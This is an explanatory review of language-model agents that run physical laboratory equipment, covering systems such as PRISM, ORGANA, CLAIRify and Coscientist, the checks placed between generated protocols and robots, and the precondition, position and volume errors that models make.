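# Language-model agents on physical laboratory equipment: the risks of running experiments without simulating them first

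## What does it mean for a language model to run laboratory equipment directly?

Some laboratories now let a researcher type a request in ordinary English and have machines carry it out. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, turns the request into instructions. Other programs pass those instructions to robot arms, measuring instruments and liquid handlers (machines that move measured volumes of liquid between wells or tubes). Engineers can first test the instructions in a simulation, where a collision damages no equipment. Direct execution means sending the instructions to the physical equipment without that test.

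This happens mostly in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their cycle. The software selects an experiment and translates it into a protocol, which lists the experiment's steps in order, either in prose or in a form machines can run. The equipment executes the protocol, the software analyses the data and updates its model, and the cycle repeats. In some laboratories, a statistical optimiser selects the experiments and the language model only translates them into protocols.

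A language model by itself produces only text. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) shows how that text can operate a device, using a coloured lamp and a light sensor attached to a hobbyist's computer. The model receives a list of functions, such as one that sets the lamp and reads the sensor. It responds to a request with the name of a function and the values to put into it. An ordinary program reads that response, calls the function and returns the result to the model as text. Repeating this exchange in a loop creates an agent, which is a language model connected to tools, here laboratory devices, that chooses its next action based on the results of earlier ones. Because another program always sits between the model's text and the device's movement, a check can be placed there.

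### From a sentence to a moving arm

A scientist might ask a language model to "run a PCR on these samples". PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling until there is enough to detect. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) took a task of this kind from request to finished plate at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

The sentence leaves out nearly all the details, including the volumes, the temperatures and which wells hold the controls. In PRISM, a group of agents fills these in. One searches the web for a procedure, another turns it into a plan, and two more criticise and correct the plan. The result is a list of steps in rigid English, each giving a volume, a reagent, a source well, a destination well and what to do with the pipette tip. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example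 of the instruction "add the reagent and heat gently", which doesn't specify which reagent to add, how much, in what order or within what safe limits. Filling in those details takes knowledge of chemistry as well as the ability to write code. The science should be checked at this stage because mistakes are hard to catch later, when the liquid handler will dispense whatever volume it is given.

A language model then rewrites the list as a file in which every entry names a device, an action and the values the action needs. The correct PCR file has 18 entries. The first has the liquid handler, an Opentrons OT-2, mix the reactions on a plate. The other 17 cover the steps that follow. The arm carries the plate to a machine that seals it. The thermocycler, which heats and cools the reactions, opens, receives the plate, closes, runs and opens again. The arm then takes the plate to a peeler that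 removes the seal, and on to a reader that measures how brightly each well glows.

A static check tests a protocol's text or structure without running or simulating it. Argonne's control software, MADSci, runs one that confirms that every entry has its required fields, that the laboratory has the device, that the device can perform the action and that the values match what it expects. A protocol that sends the arm into a closed thermocycler passes all these checks. The open lid is a precondition, a fact that must hold before an action may go ahead. Five of the six models that Hsu and colleagues tried left out the command to open the lid.

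PRISM next runs the file in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular laboratory that accepts the same commands as the real one. If the protocol passes, a researcher checks that it makes scientific sense. In direct execution, the file goes to the equipment without being run in the twin. Even a good twin leaves a simulation gap, the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the real equipment and materials do. PRISM's twin covers colliding arms and missing plates, but not liquids, chemistry or biology.

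The control software now sends out the entries one at a time. Each device has a driver, a program that turns a named command such as "open" into the signals the device needs. Several kinds of check are possible at this point. In *PUDA* (2026), a software framework for self-driving laboratories, an agent may combine named commands but cannot rewrite the drivers during an experiment. A person can also hold back any command that heats a reactor, applies a voltage or uses up a sample. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) sets limits on physical values in a program that connects the agent to the robot.

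A runtime monitor is software that inspects commands and device states during a run and can stop the run. It can compare each command with the current state of the bench. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that the code alone is not enough to determine whether a command is safe. A valid line of code may draw from an empty well or pipette into a plate with its lid on.

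The motors come last. An interlock is a device-level mechanism that blocks an unsafe action whatever command the controlling software sends, such as the switch that keeps a centrifuge from spinning with its lid up. After the arm moves, an instrument can confirm that the step happened. *LabApprentice* (2026), a system in which an agent learns wet-laboratory tasks by doing them, uses the laboratory's own instruments to verify individual steps.

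### Writing, planning and moving

When people say "the AI" runs a laboratory, they are often describing three jobs done by different software: writing the protocol, planning the robot's actions and operating the equipment. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CLAIRify that separates these jobs clearly. A GPT-3 language model writes the protocol in XDL, a chemical description language that lists hardware, reagents and steps. A rule-based verifier returns any errors and the model tries again, for at most ten rounds. The protocol specifies that water goes into the beaker, but not how an arm should reach it. A separate task and motion planner uses the protocol and the camera's view of the bench to choose the order of actions, together with robot movements that make each action geometrically possible. The arm, scale and stirrer then execute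 the plan through their own software.

The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because the fault can lie in any layer. The model may write down ten times the right volume, the planner may compute a correct path to a recorded flask position that is two centimetres off, or the pipette may receive a correct command and draw in air. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, warn against crediting the language model with what a whole system achieved unless an experiment has isolated the model's contribution. Similarly, a crash is weak evidence about the language model until someone has found out which layer caused it.

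Some systems have no intermediate planner. The arm in PRISM moves only between predefined configurations. Engineers set in advance how it reaches the sealer or the reader, and a "transfer" command replays those movements. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, find that most laboratory robots still follow scripts in fixed layouts and have little ability to respond to variation around them. ORGANA, a robotic chemistry assistant from the University of Toronto, instead uses a camera to locate the glassware and a planner to compute movements from the current scene (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024, *ORGANA*).

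If the arm uses fixed positions and someone nudges the sealer, the arm goes to where the sealer used to be. Planning each movement from the live scene avoids this problem but depends on a camera, and transparent labware is hard for cameras to see. Fixed positions also allow a simulation to run the exact movements that the arm will later make. A planner working from the live scene generates its movements during the run, so an earlier simulation can only test similar ones.

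### From the first laboratory robots to 2026

In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers adapted industrial robot arms to handle small laboratory vessels. Adam, a "robot scientist" from 2009, was the first machine to generate and test hypotheses by itself, in its case about the genes and enzymes of yeast. These machines could not easily take on new tasks because a specialist had to program each procedure.

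Skreta and colleagues tested CLAIRify, which appeared in March 2023, by generating protocols for 108 research procedures that they did not intend to run. They used the robot only for a separate set of basic experiments with edible household chemicals. ChemCrow appeared as a preprint later that year and in a journal in 2024 (Bran, Cox and colleagues, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*). It gave the model GPT-4 a set of 18 chemistry tools, including a connection to RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis platform, which it used to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. RoboRXN validates a procedure before running it. When it returned an error such as "not enough solvent", ChemCrow raised the quantity and resubmitted the procedure until it passed.

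*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, December 2023) described Coscientist, a system built around a GPT-4 planner with four commands: search the web, run Python, look up documentation, and perform an experiment. The Python calculations ran in an isolated container to protect the user's computer. The experiment command ran generated code directly on hardware, either an OT-2 or the instruments of Emerald Cloud Lab, which customers operate remotely.

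The team first asked Coscientist to make patterns with coloured liquids, such as filling every other line of a plate with one colour, and then moved on to two standard carbon-coupling reactions. People still moved the plates by hand in the coupling experiments, so Coscientist controlled only the pipetting, heating and shaking. Its code used the wrong name for a function of the OT-2's heater-shaker. This mistake could not move any equipment because the command did not exist. Coscientist consulted the documentation and corrected the code, which then ran, and chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions. A test at the cloud laboratory revealed a more difficult problem. The generated code ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample, so the measurement was flawed.

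A month later, ORGANA used a robot arm again. It extended CLAIRify with spoken or written conversation, perception of transparent objects, and the ability to run several devices in parallel. It ran a 19-step electrochemistry plan on a compound of interest for batteries.

By 2026, an OpenAI agent connected to the robotic laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had run more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing protein by 40 percent against a published benchmark, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Other work that year focused on how agents interact with instruments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses and interprets measurements within limits that people have approved, while separate laboratory services control the instrument. Anthropic and the Janelia Research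 Campus developed the Model Hardware Standard, which Goodlede's *AI system helps lab devices 'talk' with each other* describes as a framework through which agents can control otherwise unconnected instruments.

### The concern

In January 2026, Hsu and colleagues argued against direct execution, writing that current approaches run AI-generated protocols on hardware "despite the risks of equipment damage, material waste, and time costs". They were referring to ORGANA, which plans its movements during the run, and CLAIRify, whose verifier checks syntax and hand-written rules but does not simulate collisions. Such systems find errors by inspecting text beforehand or by monitoring the experiment as it happens, and a camera may detect a problem only after the arm has caused it.

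This criticism is somewhat overstated. Hsu and colleagues made it while introducing a simulator, and they describe risks rather than actual accidents. The earlier systems also had some safeguards. RoboRXN validated ChemCrow's procedures, and Hsu and colleagues note that two later chemistry systems, ChemAgents and LLM-RDF, rely on human checks before execution. A task and motion planner also checks some geometric constraints, such as collision avoidance, before the arm moves. The field lacked a physics simulation of the whole generated protocol that returned errors to the model for correction.

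Research groups have since taken different approaches. At Google, Delley and colleagues require every block of commands to pass a simulation before it reaches the equipment. In *LabApprentice*, published a month after their paper, the agent builds and revises programs through physical runs.

### Why a retry can do harm

An agent that writes software can run faulty code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, then read the error and start again as often as necessary. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, points out that a physical action has no sandbox. Restarting the program does not restore a consumed sample or repair a damaged robot arm.

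Repeating a command that seems to have failed is the usual remedy in software, but with laboratory equipment it may make matters worse. Suppose a PCR well should hold 15 microlitres of reagent mix and 5 of sample, and the connection drops just after the liquid handler has added the sample. The controlling program receives no confirmation and repeats the command. The well now holds 10 microlitres of sample, which dilutes the reagent mix from 75 percent of the liquid to 60. The source tube has also lost another 5 microlitres, and no later command can restore the original state.

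Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to declare, for each operation, what repeating it would do. Photographing a plate again is usually harmless, though strong light can damage some specimens. A spoiled mixture can be discarded and replaced, but this takes fresh materials and the new sample has a different history. Other operations use up the sample permanently. *BioAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to a laboratory robot. The system checks the current state of the experiment to decide whether it can retry an operation or must first restore a precondition.

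Physical errors can also be hard to recognise. If a PCR well stays dark, the sample may contain none of the target DNA, the pipette may have missed, or the reader may have given an ambiguous measurement. Xu and colleagues observe that all three can look the same to a program that registers only a low signal, and that telling them apart requires an independent physical measurement. Weighing the plate after each transfer would show whether the liquid arrived. Without such a record, the only option is to repeat the experiment, if enough sample is left.

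## How does a robot plan its movements during an experiment?

In ORGANA, the chemistry assistant from Toronto, a language model works out with the chemist what the experiment should achieve and sets the goals for the task and motion planner. The planner, not the language model, computes the trajectories, using vessel positions from the camera.

Darvish and colleagues gave ORGANA its most demanding test in electrochemistry. They measured the redox potential of a quinone, which is the voltage at which the molecule gains or loses electrons, at six pH values from 4 to 9. For each measurement, a pump mixes the solution. The arm holds an electrode against a polishing pad for 30 seconds and washes it for another 30. A potentiostat then sweeps the voltage across the solution and records the current, and the pump sends the liquid on to a pH meter.

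### From a conversation to a goal

The chemist starts by typing or talking to GPT-4, which fills in a form covering the purpose of the experiment, the equipment and reagents on the bench, one example run with the reasoning behind it, the expected result and the number of runs. The model generates one question at a time until every field has an answer. If the model cannot match the experiment to a type the software can analyse, the program exits.

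The robot then moves to where its camera can view the bench. An object detector, prompted with the words "glass object" and "plate", draws a box around each item. A second model traces each item's outline, and a depth camera measures the distance to it. The whole step takes about 20 seconds.

The purpose of each of the three beakers on the bench is not clear from a picture, so ORGANA shows the chemist each vessel in turn. The chemist describes its purpose in ordinary words, such as "this beaker is used for washing", and the language model matches the description to a name in the software. No geometric check would catch a mistake at this step. For example, if the chemist mixes up two beakers, the arm will follow a safe path to the wrong one.

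The language model next writes out one experiment in English. CLAIRify converts the text to XDL and checks the syntax with its verifier, and the planner uses the XDL steps as its goals. After each test, the model receives the results and proposes the next test, which in this case is the same measurement at the next pH.

### Moving a full vial past a beaker

ORGANA's planner uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. PDDL describes the world as a set of facts that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions and effects (the facts it changes). In an example from Darvish and colleagues, a beaker stands on a table, the arm is free, and the goal is for the beaker to be washed. Washing requires the beaker to be at the washing station, so a solver works out the sequence itself: pick up the beaker, place it at the station, and wash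 it.

PDDL alone contains no geometry. "At the washing station" is only a label, and the solver cannot use it to check whether the arm can reach the station without hitting something. *PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) closed this gap by adding streams. A stream combines a procedure that generates candidate values, such as grips or paths, with a declaration of the facts that every generated value will satisfy. The solver can reason with those facts and treat the procedure as a black box.

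Suppose that a full vial stands in a rack on the left of a bench, a stirrer stands on the right, and there is a beaker between them. The goal is to have the vial on the stirrer. In simplified form, the planner has these actions to work with:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the vial | The vial is in the rack, the gripper is empty, and the arm is where it can grip the vial | The gripper holds the vial |
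| Move the arm | The arm is at the start of the path, and the path is clear of every recorded object | The arm is at the end of the path |
| Put down the vial | The gripper holds the vial, and the arm is where it can set the vial on the stirrer | The vial is on the stirrer and the gripper is empty |

One stream generates ways to grip the vial. Another calculates joint angles that would put the gripper in the right place. A third calls a motion planner, which generates a path between two arm positions. The collision check is also a stream, but it only returns a pass or a failure. It tests whether the arm would touch the beaker, at its recorded location, at each position along the path. A similar test covers the vial in the gripper. If the arm would hit the beaker on the direct path, the motion planner generates another path, perhaps over the top.

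There are infinitely many grips and paths, so the solver can't try them all. ORGANA's solver mostly works optimistically. It assumes that suitable grips and paths exist, finds a sequence of actions, and only then calls the streams to find real values. If they fail, it searches for another sequence. In the vial example, it might add actions that move the beaker out of the way. Garrett and colleagues include a similar problem, in which a robot can safely grip the nearer of two blue blocks only after moving a red one. A program that chose the sequence without considering geometry could return a plan that no arm could carry out.

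### Keeping the vial upright

A planned path that avoids collisions can still tilt an open vessel enough to spill its contents. To prevent this in ORGANA's predecessor, Yoshikawa, Li and colleagues limited how far the gripper may tilt while it carries one (*Chemistry Lab Automation via Constrained Task and Motion Planning*, 2022). Darvish and colleagues use the same method and call it critical for preventing spills in their solubility and recrystallisation experiments.

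The difficulty is that a randomly chosen arm position almost never holds the vial level. The planner therefore corrects each position before using it. If *q* is the list of joint angles and *F(q)* measures how far the gripper is from the required orientation, the planner repeats the step

*q* ← *q* − *J*⁺(*q*) *F*(*q*)

until the remaining error is negligible. Here *J* describes how a small turn of each joint changes the tilt, and its pseudo-inverse *J*⁺ converts an error in tilt into a correction for the joints. Suppose the vial leans by 0.3 radians and only the wrist affects the lean, turning the vial by the same angle that it turns itself. The correction is then to turn the wrist back by 0.3 radians. With seven or eight joints, the correction spreads across all of them. The planner links the corrected positions into a network and searches it for a route that avoids the obstacles.

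Such routes are harder to find than ordinary ones. Yoshikawa and colleagues allowed a tilt of 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees, and had the planner search for paths between random positions. It succeeded 84 percent of the time with a standard seven-joint arm and 97 percent with an extra motor at the wrist. When the arm also had to pass through an intermediate point, these rates fell to 70 and 84 percent. These failures waste time but do no damage, since the arm has no path to follow and stays where it is.

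### Running several devices at once

Ordinary PDDL treats an action as instantaneous, so it can't schedule a beaker to be filled while the arm polishes an electrode. Darvish and colleagues split each action into a start and an end and added a fact that records whether each device is free. The planner searches for a schedule that keeps the total time low. To limit the search, it rounds every duration to one, two or three units of about a minute each.

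One electrochemistry test takes 19 actions, which last 21.67 minutes on average when carried out one after another. A plan that runs some actions in parallel lasts 17.10 minutes, which saves 274 seconds, but it takes 186.3 seconds to find, compared with 61.5 seconds for the sequential plan. If the planner has to start afresh for a test, the net saving is about two and a half minutes.

The preconditions still apply when devices run in parallel. About 500 seconds into the parallel run, the pump has to wait to send the solution to the pH beaker because the potentiostat is still measuring it. The chemical results were also good. ORGANA measured a fall in redox potential of 61.3 millivolts per unit of pH, compared with 62.7 for chemists who did the experiment by hand and a theoretical value of 59.

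### Is this planning "on the fly"?

Hsu and colleagues write that ORGANA solves its planning problems "on the fly as part of the protocol's execution process". This is a fair description of how it works across a series of experiments, because the language model uses the results of each test to propose the next, and the planner bases its plans on what the camera detects on the bench.

Within a single test, ORGANA plans the arm's movements from the scene it has perceived, and software checks the complete plan for collisions before the work begins. Direct execution in ORGANA therefore does not mean that the arm improvises. The system cannot replan while it is carrying out a task, which Darvish and colleagues name as a limitation because it makes the system less able to adapt when something unexpected happens.

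Some individual actions do respond to measurements. In the solubility experiment, the robot pours a little water, stirs, and uses a camera to measure how cloudy the liquid is. It repeats these steps until the solid has dissolved, so nobody needs to know the number of pours in advance. The predecessor system also looked at each object again just before grasping it and adjusted the arm's path accordingly.

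A robot can correct for a beaker that has shifted slightly by looking again, but if someone has removed the beaker, the planned sequence of actions is also wrong. Yoshikawa and colleagues assumed that disturbances would be too small to change the sequence. Handling larger ones was difficult partly because their constrained motion planner could not run in real time. Even ORGANA's sequential planner, which takes a minute, is far too slow to react when someone nudges a beaker into the arm's path.

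### What the planner's picture of the bench leaves out

A collision check compares the arm's path with the planner's own record of the scene, so it can miss a collision if that record is wrong. Yoshikawa and colleagues ran nine solubility experiments without the second look, and five succeeded. In some of the failures, the planner found no plan. In others, the arm collided with something even though the planner had checked the path in advance, because the camera had misjudged a position or the planner had used a simplified shape for an object. They give no count for each type of failure and do not mention any damage. They also report no success rate with the second look switched on, so its benefit is unknown.

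Glass makes such errors more likely because a depth camera pointed at a clear beaker often measures the distance to whatever is behind it. ORGANA compensates by using only the nearest tenth of the points in each object's outline and discarding stray points. Darvish and colleagues tested this on 135 images of 17 bench layouts, with varied lighting, backgrounds and coloured liquids. The detector was good at finding the glass, but its position estimates were off by 3.5 centimetres on average, ranging from 2.4 for a small beaker to 5.1 for a large flask.

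In the vial example, suppose the planner chooses a path that leaves three centimetres between the gripper and the beaker, and the path passes the collision check. An average-sized error in the wrong direction would use up the whole gap, and the check could not detect it. A wider safety margin would help, but on a crowded bench it may leave the planner with no possible path.

The detector can also get an object's outline wrong. It often drew its box around the brown pad of the polishing station and left out the fixture that holds the pad. A collision checker using that box would treat the fixture as empty space.

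*RoboChemist* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a different system, a robot asked to pick up a test tube of solid and heat it over a flame. ReKep, a method that relies on depth measurements, could not reconstruct the transparent tube and missed the grasp. Another method, MOKA, found the tube but chose to hold it in the middle. A planner that checks only for collisions would have accepted that grip, but Zhang and colleagues judged it unsafe for heating.

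A position that was correct at first may be out of date by the time the arm gets there, because a single test lasts 17 minutes and the full series of six takes over two hours. During that time, a person may reach in to move a vessel, or the robot may shift one while putting it down.

The planner does not model sloshing. To prevent spills, it keeps the vessel nearly level and relies on limits to the arm's speed and acceleration. Yoshikawa and colleagues saw no spills under these conditions, but they add that chemists do not normally fill beakers to the top. A vessel filled to the brim could therefore spill even if it stayed within the tilt limit throughout the movement.

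A separate controller handles pouring, and the planner only decides when to pour. The scale's readings in these experiments lagged by about three seconds, so a simple controller kept pouring during the delay and missed its target by 24.5 grams of water on average. Yoshikawa and colleagues then had the robot pour as chemists do, tipping out a little, waiting, and tipping again, which reduced the average error to 2.2 grams. The robot cannot correct an overshoot because it cannot pour the excess back.

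### Safeguards and alarms

Apart from the tilt limit, ORGANA's safeguards mostly catch mistakes and involve a person. Preconditions prevent any action whose requirements are not met. The arm moves to an intermediate position before inserting anything into a vessel, which lowers the risk of a collision during insertion. Darvish and colleagues did not test solutions above pH 9 because of safety concerns in the robotics laboratory.

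The remaining safeguard is that ORGANA alerts the chemist to unexpected results. After each test, the language model compares the measurements with what the chemist said to expect. In one example, the potential should have become more negative as the pH rose, but it went from −0.681 to −0.492 volts, and ORGANA prompted the chemist for an explanation. The chemist might reply that the pump had stuck, or that the test should be repeated.

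Darvish and colleagues tested the alarm with eight chemists. It went off in 3 of 40 normal experiments and missed 1 of 8 with planted errors. These figures are weak evidence about physical safety because no robot was moving during this part of the study. The software replayed stored measurements, and every planted error was a repeat of the previous reading. The study shows that the model could usually detect a number that broke the expected pattern.

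Such an alarm also comes after the measurement, so it cannot warn of a collision. If the arm knocked over a beaker, the first sign might be a strange voltage several minutes later. The alarm can also misfire on real equipment. In the published log of one full run, ORGANA called for a person after the fourth test, although the pH and the voltage both fitted the trend, and the chemist replied "go".

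ORGANA completed solubility tests twice, recrystallisation once, a pH demonstration once and the full electrochemistry series two or three times (the paper gives both figures). Darvish and colleagues do not report how many attempts failed. Their results show that the method can work on a real bench, but there are too few to estimate how often the arm would hit something.

### Replanning during a run

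A robot can only change its plan if it detects that something has gone wrong, and many robots cannot detect this. According to *PREVENT* (2025), mobile robots in chemistry laboratories tend to work without such feedback. They have laser scanners to avoid collisions while driving and force sensors that register unexpected obstacles, but a robot may drop a vial and carry on without noticing. In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) combined several types of sensor to verify that a robot had inserted a rack or capped a vial, which can expose people to toxic chemicals if it is badly capped.

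How a robot should respond depends on the problem. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, distinguishes a changed position, which calls for a new movement, from a failed placement, which calls for a recovery. ORGANA's predecessor could handle small changes in position. Recovery is harder because it may require different actions.

The simplest way for a robot to recover from a failed step is to repeat it. In RoboChemist, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, inspects the bench after each subtask and has the robot repeat any subtask that failed. Zhang and colleagues tested seven basic tasks, such as stirring and pouring, 20 times each. The average success rate was 82 percent without these checks and retries and 94 percent with them. Repetition suits a neutralisation experiment, where the robot should keep adding acid until the pink indicator turns colourless,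 but it is a poor response to a pour that missed the beaker.

*Robo-MLT* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further and rewrites the rest of the plan. Its two-armed robot handles blood tubes. For a blood gas test, the robot takes a tube, removes and discards the cap, docks the tube with the analyser, inserts it, withdraws it and throws it away. A vision-language model writes the list of steps at the start. A small monitoring program then inspects recent camera images every three-quarters of a second and decides whether to continue the current step, start the next one or replan. The program keeps a record of the current step because a tube waiting to go into the analyser looks much like one waiting to come out.

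To test recovery, an operator took the tube out of the gripper during a run. The robot dealt correctly with the remaining tubes in 18 of 20 blood gas runs and in 17 of 20 runs of a sorting task. It recovered in none when replanning was switched off. Without the monitor, when only a 30-second timeout could trigger replanning, it recovered in 13 blood gas runs and 11 sorting runs.

When Zeng and colleagues tested a general vision-language model on recordings of the blood gas task, it marked a step as finished too early at 220 of 335 transitions. Their own monitor, which was trained on this task and used several images in sequence, got 333 right. Marking a step as finished too early can be dangerous in a laboratory, because the next step may require a door to be open or a tube to be out of the way.

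The recovery figures support only limited conclusions. The monitor had been trained on the same kind of intervention that the operator made, and the tests covered two tasks in one workspace. Even without interference, the robot failed to finish 18 percent of the blood gas runs and 30 percent of the sorting runs. The monitor also replans only after three warnings in a row, which take at least a second and a half. That is quick enough for a missing tube but probably too slow to stop an arm from hitting something. The arm's movements come from a controller trained on human demonstrations, so replanning changes the order of steps without adding a collision check like the one ORGANA's planner performs.

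In *Self-Building Labs* (November 2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues, a team that includes several of ORGANA's developers, instead plan the arm's movements in a digital twin before sending them to the robot. They use a fast motion planner called cuRobo, as does *MATTERIX* (2026), a digital-twin project led by ORGANA's first author. Their planned paths were accurate enough for carrying a plate across the laboratory. Gripping and inserting the plate needed millimetre precision, which the twin could not guarantee, so the agent worked out those movements on the real robot with a camera and a force sensor.

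Bai and colleagues found that an agent reasoning about every movement was too slow for a chemical workflow. Once the agent had a reliable procedure, it wrote that procedure as an ordinary program with sensor checks and recovery steps. The program runs without the language model unless conditions arise that the program doesn't cover. This approach still depends on the equipment reporting its faults. Some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell that the step had gone wrong.

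## What errors do language models make in instructions for laboratory machines?

Many mistakes in a generated protocol are in the text before any machine runs it. A step may need a condition that earlier steps have not met, such as an open lid. It may give the wrong location for an object, or require a movement that the shape of the equipment makes impossible. A quantity may be wrong or missing. Some steps may also spoil the experiment even though the machines can carry them out.

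Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, divide errors into only two categories. An "execution hallucination" is a command that breaks the equipment's rules, and a "reasoning hallucination" is a missing step, a wrong order or a misread condition. A missing command to open a lid fits both descriptions, so a finer division is more useful for deciding what to check.

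### Plates and closed lids

Hsu and colleagues asked six models to turn the PCR workflow from PRISM, already planned in English, into a file for the laboratory's control software. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, all run with default settings. The prompt described the actions each device can perform and any special requirements it has. The researchers then compared each model's first file with the correct sequence of 18 steps.

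GPT-5 made no errors, though its file contained one unnecessary but harmless transfer. The other five models' files all had the arm put a plate into a closed thermocycler and later into a closed plate reader. On real equipment, this would ruin the experiment and might damage the devices.

In the step-by-step comparison in the preprint by Hsu and colleagues, only Claude Opus 4.1 seems to have omitted the commands to open the two devices. The other four models wrote them only after the transfer, when the arm would already have hit the device. The paper, however, describes all five models as having omitted them.

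Most of these files open the thermocycler correctly later, when the arm has to take the plate out. By then the file contains an explicit "close" command, which may have helped the models. Nothing earlier in the file records that the device starts closed. Hsu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the thermocycler and the reader need an extra command that the laboratory's other devices do not.

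Whether the error causes a collision also depends on the state of the bench. The correct workflow ends with both devices open. If a technician ran Claude Opus 4.1's file right after it, and nobody had closed the devices, the arm would not collide with them. The same file could fail the next morning if the devices were closed by then. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is correct.

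The test covered one attempt per model on one workflow, which is too little to estimate a failure rate. But five models from two companies made the same mistake at the same two points, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Why a score of 0.94 can hide a collision

Hsu and colleagues scored each file with F1, a common measure of how well a result matches a reference. If TP is the number of correct steps, FP the number of extra steps and FN the number of missing steps, then

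F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A perfect match scores 1. Claude Opus 4.1 had 16 correct steps, two missing and none extra, so it scored 32/34, or 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "open" commands late, and each late command counts as both a missing step and an extra one. These three models therefore each scored 32/36, or 0.89, which the paper prints as 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made further errors and scored 0.82.

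The machines would complete only five steps of that file, despite its almost perfect score of 0.94. They would mix the reactions, seal the plate and start moving it towards the thermocycler. On the sixth step, the arm would push the plate into the closed device, and the other ten steps could not run.

The score is misleading because F1 gives every step the same weight, while the damage depends on which step is wrong. A file that leaves out any one of the 18 steps scores 34/35, or 0.97:

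| Step left out | F1 | Result on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Open the thermocycler before the plate arrives | 0.97 | The arm pushes the plate into a closed device |
| Peel the seal off the plate | 0.97 | The reader measures the wells through the seal |
| Open the plate reader at the end | 0.97 | The finished plate stays inside until someone opens the reader |

Scores that compare the wording of two protocols can be even less informative. If a score only counts shared words, a protocol that opens the thermocycler just after the plate arrives, instead of just before, still matches the correct one perfectly. A tenfold error in volume, such as 50 microlitres instead of 5, changes only one character. Such scores can also penalise harmless differences. In this PCR protocol the liquid handler can add the reagents in any order, but a different order may lower the score.

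For physical safety, a more useful test is whether the whole protocol can run without violating a precondition. One of the six files passed this test. A high success rate for individual steps can also be misleading when the protocol is long. *LabApprentice* cites the example of a workflow with 20 operations, which succeeds only about 82 percent of the time even though each operation succeeds 99 percent of the time.

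### Where the plate is and which way it faces

To write a correct protocol, a model has to track where every plate is after each move. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a deliberately flawed plan that processed two plates one after the other but would eventually require both to be in the plate reader at the same time. The reader holds only one plate. The model did not notice the conflict while writing the file, which ended with both plates in the reader.

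Each of the two transfer commands is fine by itself because it sends a plate to a device that accepts plates. The error is that the first plate is still inside the device, so a check that looks at one line at a time would miss it. The model found this conflict when asked to review its work, but it still overlooked the closed lids.

The same file from Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got the plate's orientation wrong. A standard microplate is a rectangle of about 128 by 85 millimetres, and the laboratory's devices differ in how the plate has to be turned when the arm picks it up or puts it down. The file's orientations at the two ends of a transfer did not match, so the plate would have hit the arm or the device.

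Models also write instructions that require a robotic arm to carry labware beyond its reach or stack plates in ways the deck layout does not allow. These errors are hard to spot in a protocol because it contains names instead of distances. The command "transfer the plate to the sealer" reads the same whether the sealer is within the arm's reach or across the room, so the reader needs to know the laboratory's layout to find the mistake.

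These examples show that a model can make such errors even when every command has the right form. But they come from one model and a plan that Hsu and colleagues designed to cause problems, so they aren't evidence of how common the errors are.

### Wrong and missing quantities

In PRISM, language models also plan how much of each liquid goes where. Hsu and colleagues tested five of the six models on this task, leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

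They used two kinds of prompt, and the detailed one listed the volumes. According to the *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026), each test well receives 20 microlitres of a ready-made reagent mix and 5 microlitres each of water, forward primer, reverse primer and template DNA, for a total of 40. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where the copying starts. The control wells receive no template DNA, so they need 10 microlitres of water to reach the same total.

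Suppose a model also gives the control wells 5 microlitres of water. They will hold 35 microlitres instead of 40, and the reagent mix will make up 57 percent of the liquid instead of 50. The liquid handler can carry out these steps, but the control wells, which should differ from the test wells only in the DNA, will also differ in the concentration of everything else.

The other prompt gave the models a goal, a deck layout and a few limits, and left them to work out the volumes. The liquid handler should transfer at least 5 microlitres at a time, and a well holds at most 100. If the supplier's recipe calls for 3 microlitres of primer, the model has to scale up the whole recipe by at least two thirds. If it increases only the primer to 5 microlitres, the transfer will be accurate but the mixture will have the wrong proportions. If it scales the recipe up too far, the source wells won't hold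 enough reagent.

The models often had trouble calculating volumes. Some of the Claude and Gemini models scaled volumes to impractical levels or changed steps that had been correct. With the less detailed prompt, only GPT-5 calculated the volumes correctly when several agents shared the work. When a single agent did all the work, the two Gemini models got the volumes right, while GPT-5 and the two Claude models did not. GPT-5 made its quantity errors in planning, not in writing the robot file, and corrected them after two rounds.

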